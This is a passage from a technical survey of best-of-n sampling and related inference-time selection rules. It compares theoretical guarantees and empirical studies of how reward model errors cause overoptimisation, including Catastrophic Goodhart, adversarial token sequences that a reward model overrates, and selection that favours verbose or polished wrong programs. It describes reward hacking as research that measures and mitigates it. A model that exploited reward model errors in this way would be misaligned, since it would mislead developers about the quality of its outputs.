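| Samples | Best-of-N, win rate by score | Best-of-N, returns the worthless response | Top 1/16, win rate by score | Top 1/16, returns the worthless response |
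|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.1% | 0.16% | 94.1% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 0.16% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 2.5% | 96.7% | 0.16% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 9.7% | 96.8% | 0.16% |

Leaving out constant factors, the regret of the top-fraction rule is at most

E_M(q, p) + M × ε_pw + 1/N

No term in the guarantee grows with N, so extra samples cannot weaken it. They also add little, since the win rate by score cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2M), or 96.9% when M is 16. The developer still has to choose M, and the rule fails if the reward model overrates most of the responses in its top 1/M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when developers don't need protection against drawing too many samples.

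The guarantees become weaker when the baseline is a strong outside model, as in AlpacaEval. Sriraman and Block assume that the baseline makes no response more than L times as likely as the reference model does, and the error terms then grow by a factor of L. For the top-fraction rule, the 1/N term also becomes √(M/N), which is 0.5 with N = 64 samples and M = 16. L could be enormous, because a strong model may often write text that a weaker one almost never produces. Sriraman and Block adopt this limit to keep the proof simple, although they have doubts about similar limits on comparison policies.

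### A case where the χ² penalty does worse

Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ²-regularised policy, which InferenceTimePessimism approximates, can have a win-rate regret arbitrarily many times that of the top-fraction rule, even with the best β. The table shows one version of the three-response example in their proof, with the β that minimises the χ² policy's regret and enough samples for the top-fraction rule to reach its limit.

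| Response | Probability under the reference model | Score | True reward | Top tenth by score | χ² policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 90.8% |
| Bad | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1% | 9.2% |

The χ² policy favours the bad response because that response scores ten times as high as the good one. The top-fraction rule is unaffected by the size of that gap. Compared with a policy that always gives the good response, the regret is 0.95 percentage points for the top-fraction rule, 4.5 for best-of-n with the best choice of n (38), and 8.7 for the χ² policy.

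The top-fraction rule also has the higher expected true reward, 0.99 against 0.91, so the choice of win rate does not explain this result. The reward model orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but its scores are far from the true rewards. Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on squared error, so it provides almost no assurance here. Converting the scores to quantiles first, and assigning tied responses the midpoint of their quantile range, would cut the χ² policy's share of bad responses to about 1.1%. The example is therefore a strong argument against using uncalibrated scores with a χ² penalty, but a weaker one against the penalty itself.

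### Why the two optimality results do not conflict

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible expected reward even with the ideal n. Sriraman and Block explain that such proofs assign high rewards to responses that the reference model rarely produces, and that these responses have little effect on win rate. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a reward of 1,000 and all others have a reward of 1. If the comparison policy returns the high-reward response 5% of the time and a selection rule never does, the rule's regret is about 50 in expected reward but only 2.5 percentage points in win rate.

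The two papers also make different assumptions about the reward model, which matters at least as much. In Huang and colleagues' proof, all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. To show that a large n can do harm, they use scores that are close to the true rewards but rank the responses in the opposite order. The squared error is small, but the pairwise error is about 40%. Best-of-n then usually returns the worst response, which lowers expected reward only slightly but lowers win rate a great deal. Sriraman and Block's bound is uninformative for such a reward model, so the two results are compatible.

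A small pairwise error also does not guarantee a high expected reward. Suppose the reward model gives its top score to 10% of all responses. Of these top-scoring responses, 99% are worth V, and the other 1% are worth nothing, as are all lower-scoring responses. A rule that picks at random among the top-scoring responses loses half a percentage point in win rate compared with a policy that always returns a valuable one. It also loses V/100 in expected reward, which can be arbitrarily large if V is unbounded.

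When responses are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find best-of-n close to optimal if n is well chosen. Schweisthal and colleagues found that on GSM8K, as n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n peaked and then fell for three reference models, while the average score of the returned responses kept rising. Since accuracy determines the win rate on such a task, the win rate must also have peaked and fallen.

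### Choosing a measure for a deployment

Expected reward suits a system whose results have a natural unit, such as money earned, minutes saved or tests passed. These quantities add up across users, so an occasional large gain can make up for many small losses. Win rate is easier to defend for essays, advice and conversation, where people can say which response they prefer but cannot reliably say by how much. It also matches a common product question, whether users will prefer a new system to the current one.

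Win rate can hide rare but severe failures. If the baseline's responses are always worth 1, a policy whose responses are worth 2 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the rest has a win rate of 99% but a mean reward of about −8. Expected reward reveals the problem only if the reward scale reflects how severe the harm is, and a reward model trained on comparisons may not learn this. People would almost always prefer a good response to either a useless or a dangerous one, so those comparisons reveal little about how much worse the dangerous one is.

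A developer worried about such failures can measure them separately. Hanneke and colleagues define success as returning an acceptable response with high probability. This definition directly limits the failure rate but treats all failures as equally bad. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports safety violations separately from safe task completion for models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, soft best-of-n reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% in one setting and raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. However, no single temperature was best for both measures under every type of error tested.

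Sriraman and Block's case for best-of-n is purely theoretical, and their paper (preprint March 2026, Conference on Learning Theory 2026) contains no experiments. There seems to be no published test of the top-fraction rule on a language model. Other recent work still uses expected reward. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines the ideal policy as the one with the highest expected true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which Block co-wrote, also uses expected true reward to compare best-of-n with pessimistic selection.

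## How often the highest-scoring responses are bad ones

The arguments for caution all depend on reward models sometimes giving their highest scores to poor responses. How cautious a selection rule should be depends on how often this happens and how many samples it takes before the errors outweigh the benefit of choosing among them. Measurements since 2022 show that both vary widely with the task and the reward model.

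### A reward model in place of human judges

Tracking true reward as n grows takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Each smaller model selected among responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the gold model scored the responses it selected.

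As n grew, the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n, this curve fitted the results:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gold reward is scaled so that the reference model's average is zero and one unit is one standard deviation. α determines how quickly selection helps at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation counteracts the gain.

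The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 0.8 standard deviations with about 150 samples and would not fall to zero until about 24 million. Because d grows with the square root of log n, a decline that looks steep when plotted against d can be slow as n increases.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not follow as simple a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many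 comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold scores for both peaked and began to decline at almost the same KL divergence.

The experiments also limit how much best-of-n's efficiency per nat counts in its favour. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold scores and to overoptimise. But when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal reward model scores, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods.

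### Why noise alone does not explain a decline

Gao and colleagues link α and β to two different problems. The first is random noise. If a score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a response's expected true reward rises with its score, but by a smaller amount. The ratio is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores two points above average has an expected quality only one point above average. Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection, which lowers α, but it never makes a higher score predict a worse response.

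They attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps. When n is large, the sample is more likely to include an overlong answer that gets the highest score.

These measurements depend on the gold model, which is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the smaller ones. The gold model and the smaller models may therefore share errors that the experiment cannot detect. The experiment also doesn't measure the difference between the labels and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

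### How much the training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the value of n up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts.

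The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the peak improves slowly with more data. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992 for √(log M)), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

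A simple model explains the slow growth. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and a share p of these are suitable answers to a given prompt. Whatever the policy, its average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

The gain also cannot exceed σ × √(2 × KL), the limit that Mroueh derived for scores. Once the limit set by the data is the lower of the two, increasing n can add little further gain.

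This result predicts that true reward levels off rather than declines. The proof assumes that each response's score is its average true reward given all the comparisons, and choosing by such a score never reduces expected true reward. Expected true reward falls only when scores differ from that average, so the next question is where in the ranking they differ.

### True reward at each point in the ranking

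Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at score quantile u. The quantile of the response that best-of-n returns has density n × u^(n−1), as shown earlier. The other n − 1 responses affect the result only by scoring lower, so a returned response at quantile u still has an average true reward of Q(u). Averaging over all quantiles gives the expected true reward of best-of-n:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

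*Whether or Where?*, by Gui and colleagues, builds on this identity, which they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. It shows how a small group of high-scoring bad responses can dominate the outcome, since the top 1% of responses by score carries 47% of the weight at n = 64.

Suppose that the chance of a response being correct equals its score quantile, so that a median response is correct half the time. The exception is the top 1%, where every response is wrong. The formula becomes n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1), which gives these accuracies:

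| Samples | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 76% | 81% | 79% | 51% | 8% |

The reward model is informative about 99% of responses, yet best-of-256 is almost always wrong.

A similar formula gives the value of one more sample:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u)

The extra sample changes the result only if it outscores all the others. The factor u^n × (1 − u) is the probability that the first n samples all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. This probability is largest at u = n/(n + 1). Whether a tenth sample helps therefore depends mostly on whether Q is still rising near the 90th percentile, and whether a hundredth helps depends mostly on whether Q is still rising near the 99th.

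Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, drawing more samples never lowers V(n). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak.

### How the tail of the errors decides the outcome

The shape of Q at the highest scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward has an upper limit. A very high score could then come from a good response or from a large error on a bad one. The more sharply the probability of an error drops with its size, the more likely a high-scoring response is to be good.

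The table illustrates this with equal numbers of good responses (worth 1) and bad responses (worth 0). It gives the probability that a response with a particular score is good.

| Distribution of errors | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 64% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
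| Normal, but twice as wide for bad responses | 69% | 45% | 2% | under 0.1% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9. A response that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly a good one with an error of 9, and true reward keeps improving as n grows. The improvement becomes very slow because the highest score grows only as the square root of log n.

If a reward model's errors follow a Laplace distribution, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor. A score of 10 is then no better evidence of quality than a score of 1, so the quality of best-of-n responses levels off as n grows.

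Student's t is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. An error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9, so an extreme score is weak evidence of whether the response is good or bad. As n grows, the true reward of best-of-n returns to the reference model's average. The true reward peaks at a smaller n when there are fewer degrees of freedom, because the tail is heavier. In this good-or-bad example, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five.

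The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which selection can do harm even with normally distributed errors. Good responses score one point higher on average, but bad responses have more variable scores and so account for nearly all the extreme ones. In one set of simulations where errors were largest for bad responses, Gui and colleagues found that the quality of best-of-n responses declined in four of six settings. In the setting with the largest decline, it fell below that of a random draw.

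Improving the reward model's overall accuracy can delay a decline in true reward without preventing it. In simulations with a heavy-tailed error (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best n from 12 to 32. True reward still fell after that, but by less. If even a small proportion of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normally distributed, true reward eventually returns to the average, though this happens later when the proportion is smaller.

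### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about training with a KL penalty. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose that one in t² of a policy's responses scores above t, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. Raising that share to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, but the new policy's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.00015 nats. If the high scores come from errors in the reward model, true reward hardly changes, so a KL penalty does not prevent this kind of reward hacking.

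Best-of-n would need about 10 million samples to produce the change in this example. Another of their theorems is closer to selection because it covers keeping only responses that score above a threshold. When errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average true reward to its level before any filtering. When errors have a light enough tail and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward rises indefinitely.

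Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling-7B. Starling's scores looked approximately normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model but were ambiguous for sequences of random tokens. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked approximately normally distributed.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

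The results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, because the tests measured the scores, not the errors in those scores. The theorems that guarantee good outcomes also assume that errors are independent of true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

### A test on public data

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in real reward models using PPE, a public collection of prompts with 32 responses each. The responses come from four language models and can be checked for correctness. They cover five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and writing short Python programs. Testing 13 reward models on all five tasks gave 65 pairings of task and reward model.

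In six of the 65 pairings, all on the Python task MBPP+, the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt were less accurate than the average of all 32.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
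| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall as n increased. For the four models whose best n is 1, selection was harmful from the start. These four also ranked fewer than half of all pairs correctly, so their errors were not confined to the highest-scoring responses. One of them, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the problem.

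The wrong programs that these models scored highly were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include an explanation, but less likely to contain examples or checks. This pattern is consistent with reward models that respond to presentation, but it does not prove that presentation caused the high scores.

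The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four responses were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but almost 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also selected better-than-average programs from some language models and worse-than-average programs from others, so a reward model that is safe to use with one language model may not be safe with another.

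Starling-7B appears here although its scores looked light-tailed in the tests by Kwa and colleagues. Those tests used chat text and random tokens, so the findings do not contradict each other. But together they show that a light-tailed distribution of scores on one kind of text gives little assurance about scores on another.

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics questions and scored them with four newer reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline up to n = 256 with any of them. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, accuracy on the harder questions peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. This answer-only input also presented the answer as if the user had written it. The missing question was probably not the main reason for the decline, because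 replacing the question with a placeholder in the normal chat format caused no clear decline.

### Predicting trouble and limiting n

For each pairing in the public data, Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide whether to limit n. If the top four responses were less accurate than average, they set n to the value that worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept n at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated the process.

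Limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six problem pairings, but by only 0.85 points on average across all 65. For models such as Starling-7B, much of the benefit came from not selecting at all. A version of soft best-of-n that used ranks instead of raw scores produced similar gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points.

A limit on n clearly helped in nine of the 130 half-by-half tests. Gui and colleagues calculated an AUC for each of three warning signs to see whether they could predict these cases. The AUC is the probability that a warning sign is stronger in a randomly chosen case where the limit helped than in one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

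| Warning sign | AUC |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy among the top four responses | 0.983 |
| Low accuracy in ranking pairs overall | 0.972 |
| Wide spread of scores at the top | 0.355 |

Overall ranking accuracy, which many benchmarks already report, worked almost as well as the measure designed for the purpose, and the difference was within the margin of error. In theory, a reward model can rank well overall and still give its highest scores to bad responses, but in these data the models that made this error also ranked poorly overall.

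The spread of scores did not help. Scores alone do not show whether correct or incorrect responses are more common among the highest-scoring ones, which is what matters. Best-of-Tails and other methods that use unlabeled scores to set how cautiously they select responses rely on different statistics, which Gui and colleagues did not test.

### Verifiers that pass wrong answers

Coding and mathematics problems often come with a partial check, such as a few unit tests. Stroebl and colleagues examine such checks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). With a perfect verifier, a system could keep sampling until it found a correct solution, but unit tests and language model judges accept some incorrect ones.

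A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose a solution is correct with probability a, every correct solution passes, and an incorrect one passes with probability f. If the system returns the first solution that passes, its accuracy is

a / (a + (1 − a) × f)

If 20% of attempts are correct, all of those pass, and 10% of wrong attempts also pass, then a passing solution is right 71% of the time. If 2% of attempts are correct, that falls to 17%. More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but they don't make a passing solution more likely to be right. If the reference model never solves a problem and any of its wrong answers can pass, unlimited sampling always ends with a wrong answer.

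This has the same form as the Laplace plateau, where every high score provides the same amount of evidence. A learned verifier that ranks solutions can do worse than this, and Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy declined when the verifier ranked more than about 400 samples.

### Whether benchmarks identify reward models that select well

Benchmarks usually test whether a reward model prefers the better of a few prepared responses. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and then used each one for best-of-n selection on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between average benchmark score and average best-of-n performance was 0.87.

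Reward models' scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions were especially good predictors of how well they selected responses in mathematics and programming. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and PopQA, which tests factual recall. Results on those two tasks also had little relation to results on the other selection tasks.

Two earlier benchmarks had similar results. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger best-of-n gains on programming and mathematics. In *RMB* (2024), tests that required picking the best of several responses generally correlated better with later performance than tests on pairs did, and the original RewardBench correlated poorly with it. A benchmark's design therefore affects how useful it is for choosing a reward model.

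A high correlation across many reward models helps a developer choose between two of them, but it does not show the n at which either begins to fail or whether either suits a particular language model's responses.

### Wordiness with up to 256 samples

Reward models can also have a steady bias that keeps response quality lower than it would otherwise be but does not make it decline. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral to select responses to general chat prompts. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic language model, rated the quality of each selected response from 1 to 10 and judged whether it was needlessly long.

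| Language model | Measure | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Needlessly long | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | Quality | 4.84 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Needlessly long | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Quality | 4.16 | 4.54 | 4.43 |

Around two-thirds or more of the selected responses were too wordy, but this share barely changed as n increased sixteenfold, and quality did not fall steadily. Selection can explain only part of the wordiness, because the language models were already wordy without it. In a separate test by the same researchers, which used no selection, the judge found 53% of Qwen3-4B's responses and 66% of Llama's needlessly long.

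The reward model contributed to the selection of wordy responses. Liu and colleagues identified how its internal state varied with features such as length and confidence, and adjusted its final linear layer to depend less on them. When the adjusted model selected from the same responses, the share of wordy selections fell by 6 to 15 percentage points, and quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. An ensemble of reward models would not have helped if its members shared the bias.

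### What small pools leave open

Sampling n = 32 responses per prompt can reveal faults in the top few per cent of the ranking, but not in the top 0.1%. If every response in the top 0.1% were wrong, accuracy would fall by at most about 3 percentage points at n = 32, but the loss could reach 63 points at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that results up to a given n cannot rule out a decline at larger n, because a fault too rare to notice in that range can still dominate beyond it.

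The 59 pairings whose highest-scoring responses showed no problem are therefore good evidence about systems that draw a few dozen samples, but weak evidence about systems that draw thousands. Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K up to 256 samples, while Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with a weak reward model did worse than no selection on the same benchmark at 8,192 samples. The two studies used different reward models, so the number of samples may not be the only reason for the difference.

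## Whether the rule can be tuned without knowing the true reward

Every selection rule has a setting that controls how strongly it favours high scores: n in best-of-n, β in InferenceTimePessimism, M in the top-fraction rule and the temperature τ in soft best-of-n. The best value depends on the reward model's errors, which cannot be determined from the scores. If a reward model ranks every response to a prompt correctly, more samples always help. If the true rewards were in the opposite order but the scores were the same, the best n would be 1. A method that uses only scores cannot distinguish these cases, so it needs an assumption about the errors. Other methods need weaker assumptions but require some evidence of true reward.

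### Adapting to the shape of the scores

*Best-of-Tails*, published in March 2026, needs only scores. It estimates how each prompt's scores are distributed near the maximum and uses the result to choose between bold and cautious selection. To move smoothly between the two, it penalises departures from the reference model with the Tsallis divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D = (average of (q(y | x) / p(y | x))^(α−1) over the new policy's responses − 1) / (α − 1)

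As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it becomes the χ² divergence without the factor of ½. The method gives each sampled response a weight of

(1 + (α − 1) × s/τ)^(1/(α−1))

and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. With α near 1, the weight is exp(s/τ), as in soft best-of-n. With α = 2, it is 1 + s/τ, which rises linearly with the score. For the four responses from the earlier example and a τ of 0.3, the probabilities are:

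| α | A (0.2) | B (0.4) | C (0.6) | D (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

*Best-of-Tails* treats the linear case as InferenceTimePessimism, but InferenceTimePessimism first subtracts a threshold from the scores, so with a small β it can return D every time. The linear case has no threshold, so D's probability never exceeds 43%, however small τ is.

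The method sets α separately for each prompt, using the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tail of a distribution. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). For example, about 32% of responses score above 0.9 if κ is 2, but only about 1% do if κ is 0.5. The paper calls the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses have high scores. This differs from the previous section, where "heavy-tailed" described the reward model's errors.

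To estimate κ from N samples, the method takes the K highest scores, with K close to √N, and computes

κ = average over the top K responses of log( (1 − score of response K + 1) / (1 − score of this response) )

In the example, K is 2 and the third-highest score is 0.4. The estimate is the average of log(0.6/0.1) and log(0.6/0.4), or 1.10. The method then sets

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. A typical prompt therefore gets an α of 1.5, while one with many responses near the top gets a value closer to 2.

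### Whether heavy tails call for caution

The theoretical argument compares how much selection raises the average score with a multiplier on the reward model's error, equal to the square root of the policy's average coverage. When few responses score near the maximum, exponential weighting raises the average score more than linear weighting does. *Best-of-Tails* argues that exponential weighting makes the error multiplier too large when many responses score near the maximum. It approximates the multiplier as 1 + 1/(4τ²κ) for exponential weighting and 1 + 1/(4(τ + 1)²κ) for linear weighting. With τ at 0.1 and κ at 10, these give 3.5 and 1.02.

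The claim about average scores holds, but the claim about errors does not. The formula for exponential weighting is accurate only when τ is large compared with the range of the scores. For τ = 0.1 and κ = 10, the exact multiplier under the paper's model of the scores is 1.11, not 3.5. With κ = 0.1, where the tail is light and high scores are rare, it is 3.0. Strong exponential weighting is therefore riskier when the tail is light, because it makes rare responses much more likely. When most responses already score near the maximum, selection changes little.

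The argument also uses a single number per prompt to summarise the reward model's errors, so it does not connect the shape of the scores to where the errors are. The spread of top scores was a poor warning sign in the tests by Gui and colleagues. The Hill estimate is a different statistic, but whether it tracks errors also has to be tested directly.

The experiments are more favourable. They covered GSM8K, MATH and two MMLU subjects, with three reference models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. On general instructions from AlpacaFarm, a separate reward model supplied the true reward. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n often improved and then declined, and the cautious rule levelled off early. *Best-of-Tails* generally avoided the decline and reached a higher true reward than the cautious rule. With Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, it outperformed all the alternatives. In other cases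 it only matched the better of the bold and cautious rules, which is still useful if a developer cannot tell in advance which rule will do better.

The developer still has to choose τ, and the Hill estimate can be noisy. Its relative standard error is about 1/√K, which is 50% with 16 samples and 18% with 1,024, and the paper warns that estimates are noisy below 50 samples. The estimate also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Adding 0.05 to every score in the example raises κ from 1.10 to 1.42, although the ranking and the gaps stay the same.

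### Finding the peak with a labelled pool

A developer who can obtain the true reward for a large pool of responses can measure how more selection affects it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this once, before deployment, using an expensive reward model or a language model judge to supply the true reward.

They describe four possible patterns as selection gets stronger. True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their main theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point. This claim is too broad. Suppose the only correct responses are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles by score and those between the 99th and 99.5th. The accuracy of best-of-n is then 25% at n = 2, 7% at n = 12 and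 25% again at n = 138, and it falls toward zero as n grows further. As the previous section explained, there can't be more than one turning point if average true reward has a single peak across the score ranking.

One of Khalaf and colleagues' examples meets this condition. Average true reward at score quantile u is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile, and they scale it so that the peak equals 1. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)):

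| Samples | 1 | 4 | 12 or 13 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Their procedure, HedgeTune, finds the peak from data:

1. Collect a pool of responses with both reward model scores and true rewards.
2. Convert each score to its quantile u.
3. For a given n, average (true reward) × (1 + n × log u) × u^(n−1) over the pool.
4. Find the n at which this average is zero, and round it to a whole number.

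The average in step 3 estimates how fast expected true reward changes as n increases. The factor 1 + n × log u is positive only when u exceeds e^(−1/n), which is 0.92 for n = 12. Increasing n from 12 therefore shifts probability from responses below the 92nd percentile to those above it. When expected true reward is at its peak, the gain from the higher-ranked responses equals the loss from the others.

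An average of zero can also mark a low point or the lower of two peaks. A developer can avoid this problem by using the same pool to estimate the expected true reward at each n and comparing the estimates.

For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and adjusts the temperature until higher-ranked sampled responses no longer have a higher true reward on average. Khalaf and colleagues found this temperature harder to calculate reliably than the best n.

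They tested the idea on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a reward model they had deliberately made wrong about its highest-scoring responses. When it was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell as n increased, a well-chosen n reached the peak, and a well-chosen temperature kept true reward near the peak even when n was larger. With some reward models, any amount of selection lowered true reward.

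### Drawing a random number of samples

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which replaces n with a random number. The system draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the highest-scoring one. The quantile of the returned response then has density

(1 + μ × u) × exp(μ × (u − 1))

This is close to exp(c × u), the factor that achieves the highest win rate by score for a given KL divergence. At the same win rate, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the optimal policy's. Best-of-n with two to four samples is about 0.02 nats above the optimum, so the improvement is small.

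Best-of-Poisson is attractive mainly because μ can take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously without setting both n and a temperature. It does not correct the reward model's errors. In the experiments, its true reward peaked and then declined, much as it did with best-of-n.

### Estimating the value of best-of-n from a log

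HedgeTune needs a true reward for every response in its pool. A deployed system usually has only one response to each prompt, with one outcome, such as whether the user's problem was solved. Using such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed is a standard bandit problem called off-policy evaluation, which Schweisthal and colleagues solve for best-of-n.

The usual way to estimate a new policy's results from logged outcomes is to weight each outcome by the probability of that response under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A text-only interface doesn't provide these probabilities. For best-of-n, however, the ratio is n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of responses to the same prompt that score lower, so only the response's rank is needed. With n = 8, a response at the 90th percentile gets a weight of about 3.8, and a median response gets 0.06.

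To estimate the rank, the developer draws M more responses to each logged prompt and scores them, without needing their true rewards. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate the weight as n times the share of all groups of n − 1 extra samples in which every member scores below the logged response. If 90 of 100 extra samples score lower, the weight for n = 8 is 3.73. This estimate is unbiased for any M of at least n − 1, whereas raising the observed share of lower scores to the power n − 1 would overstate the weight on average. The same samples can be used for every n being considered.

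Weighted outcomes alone give a noisy estimate. The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise with a model that predicts true reward from the prompt and response. Each log entry contributes

predicted reward of best-of-n + weight × (observed outcome − predicted outcome)

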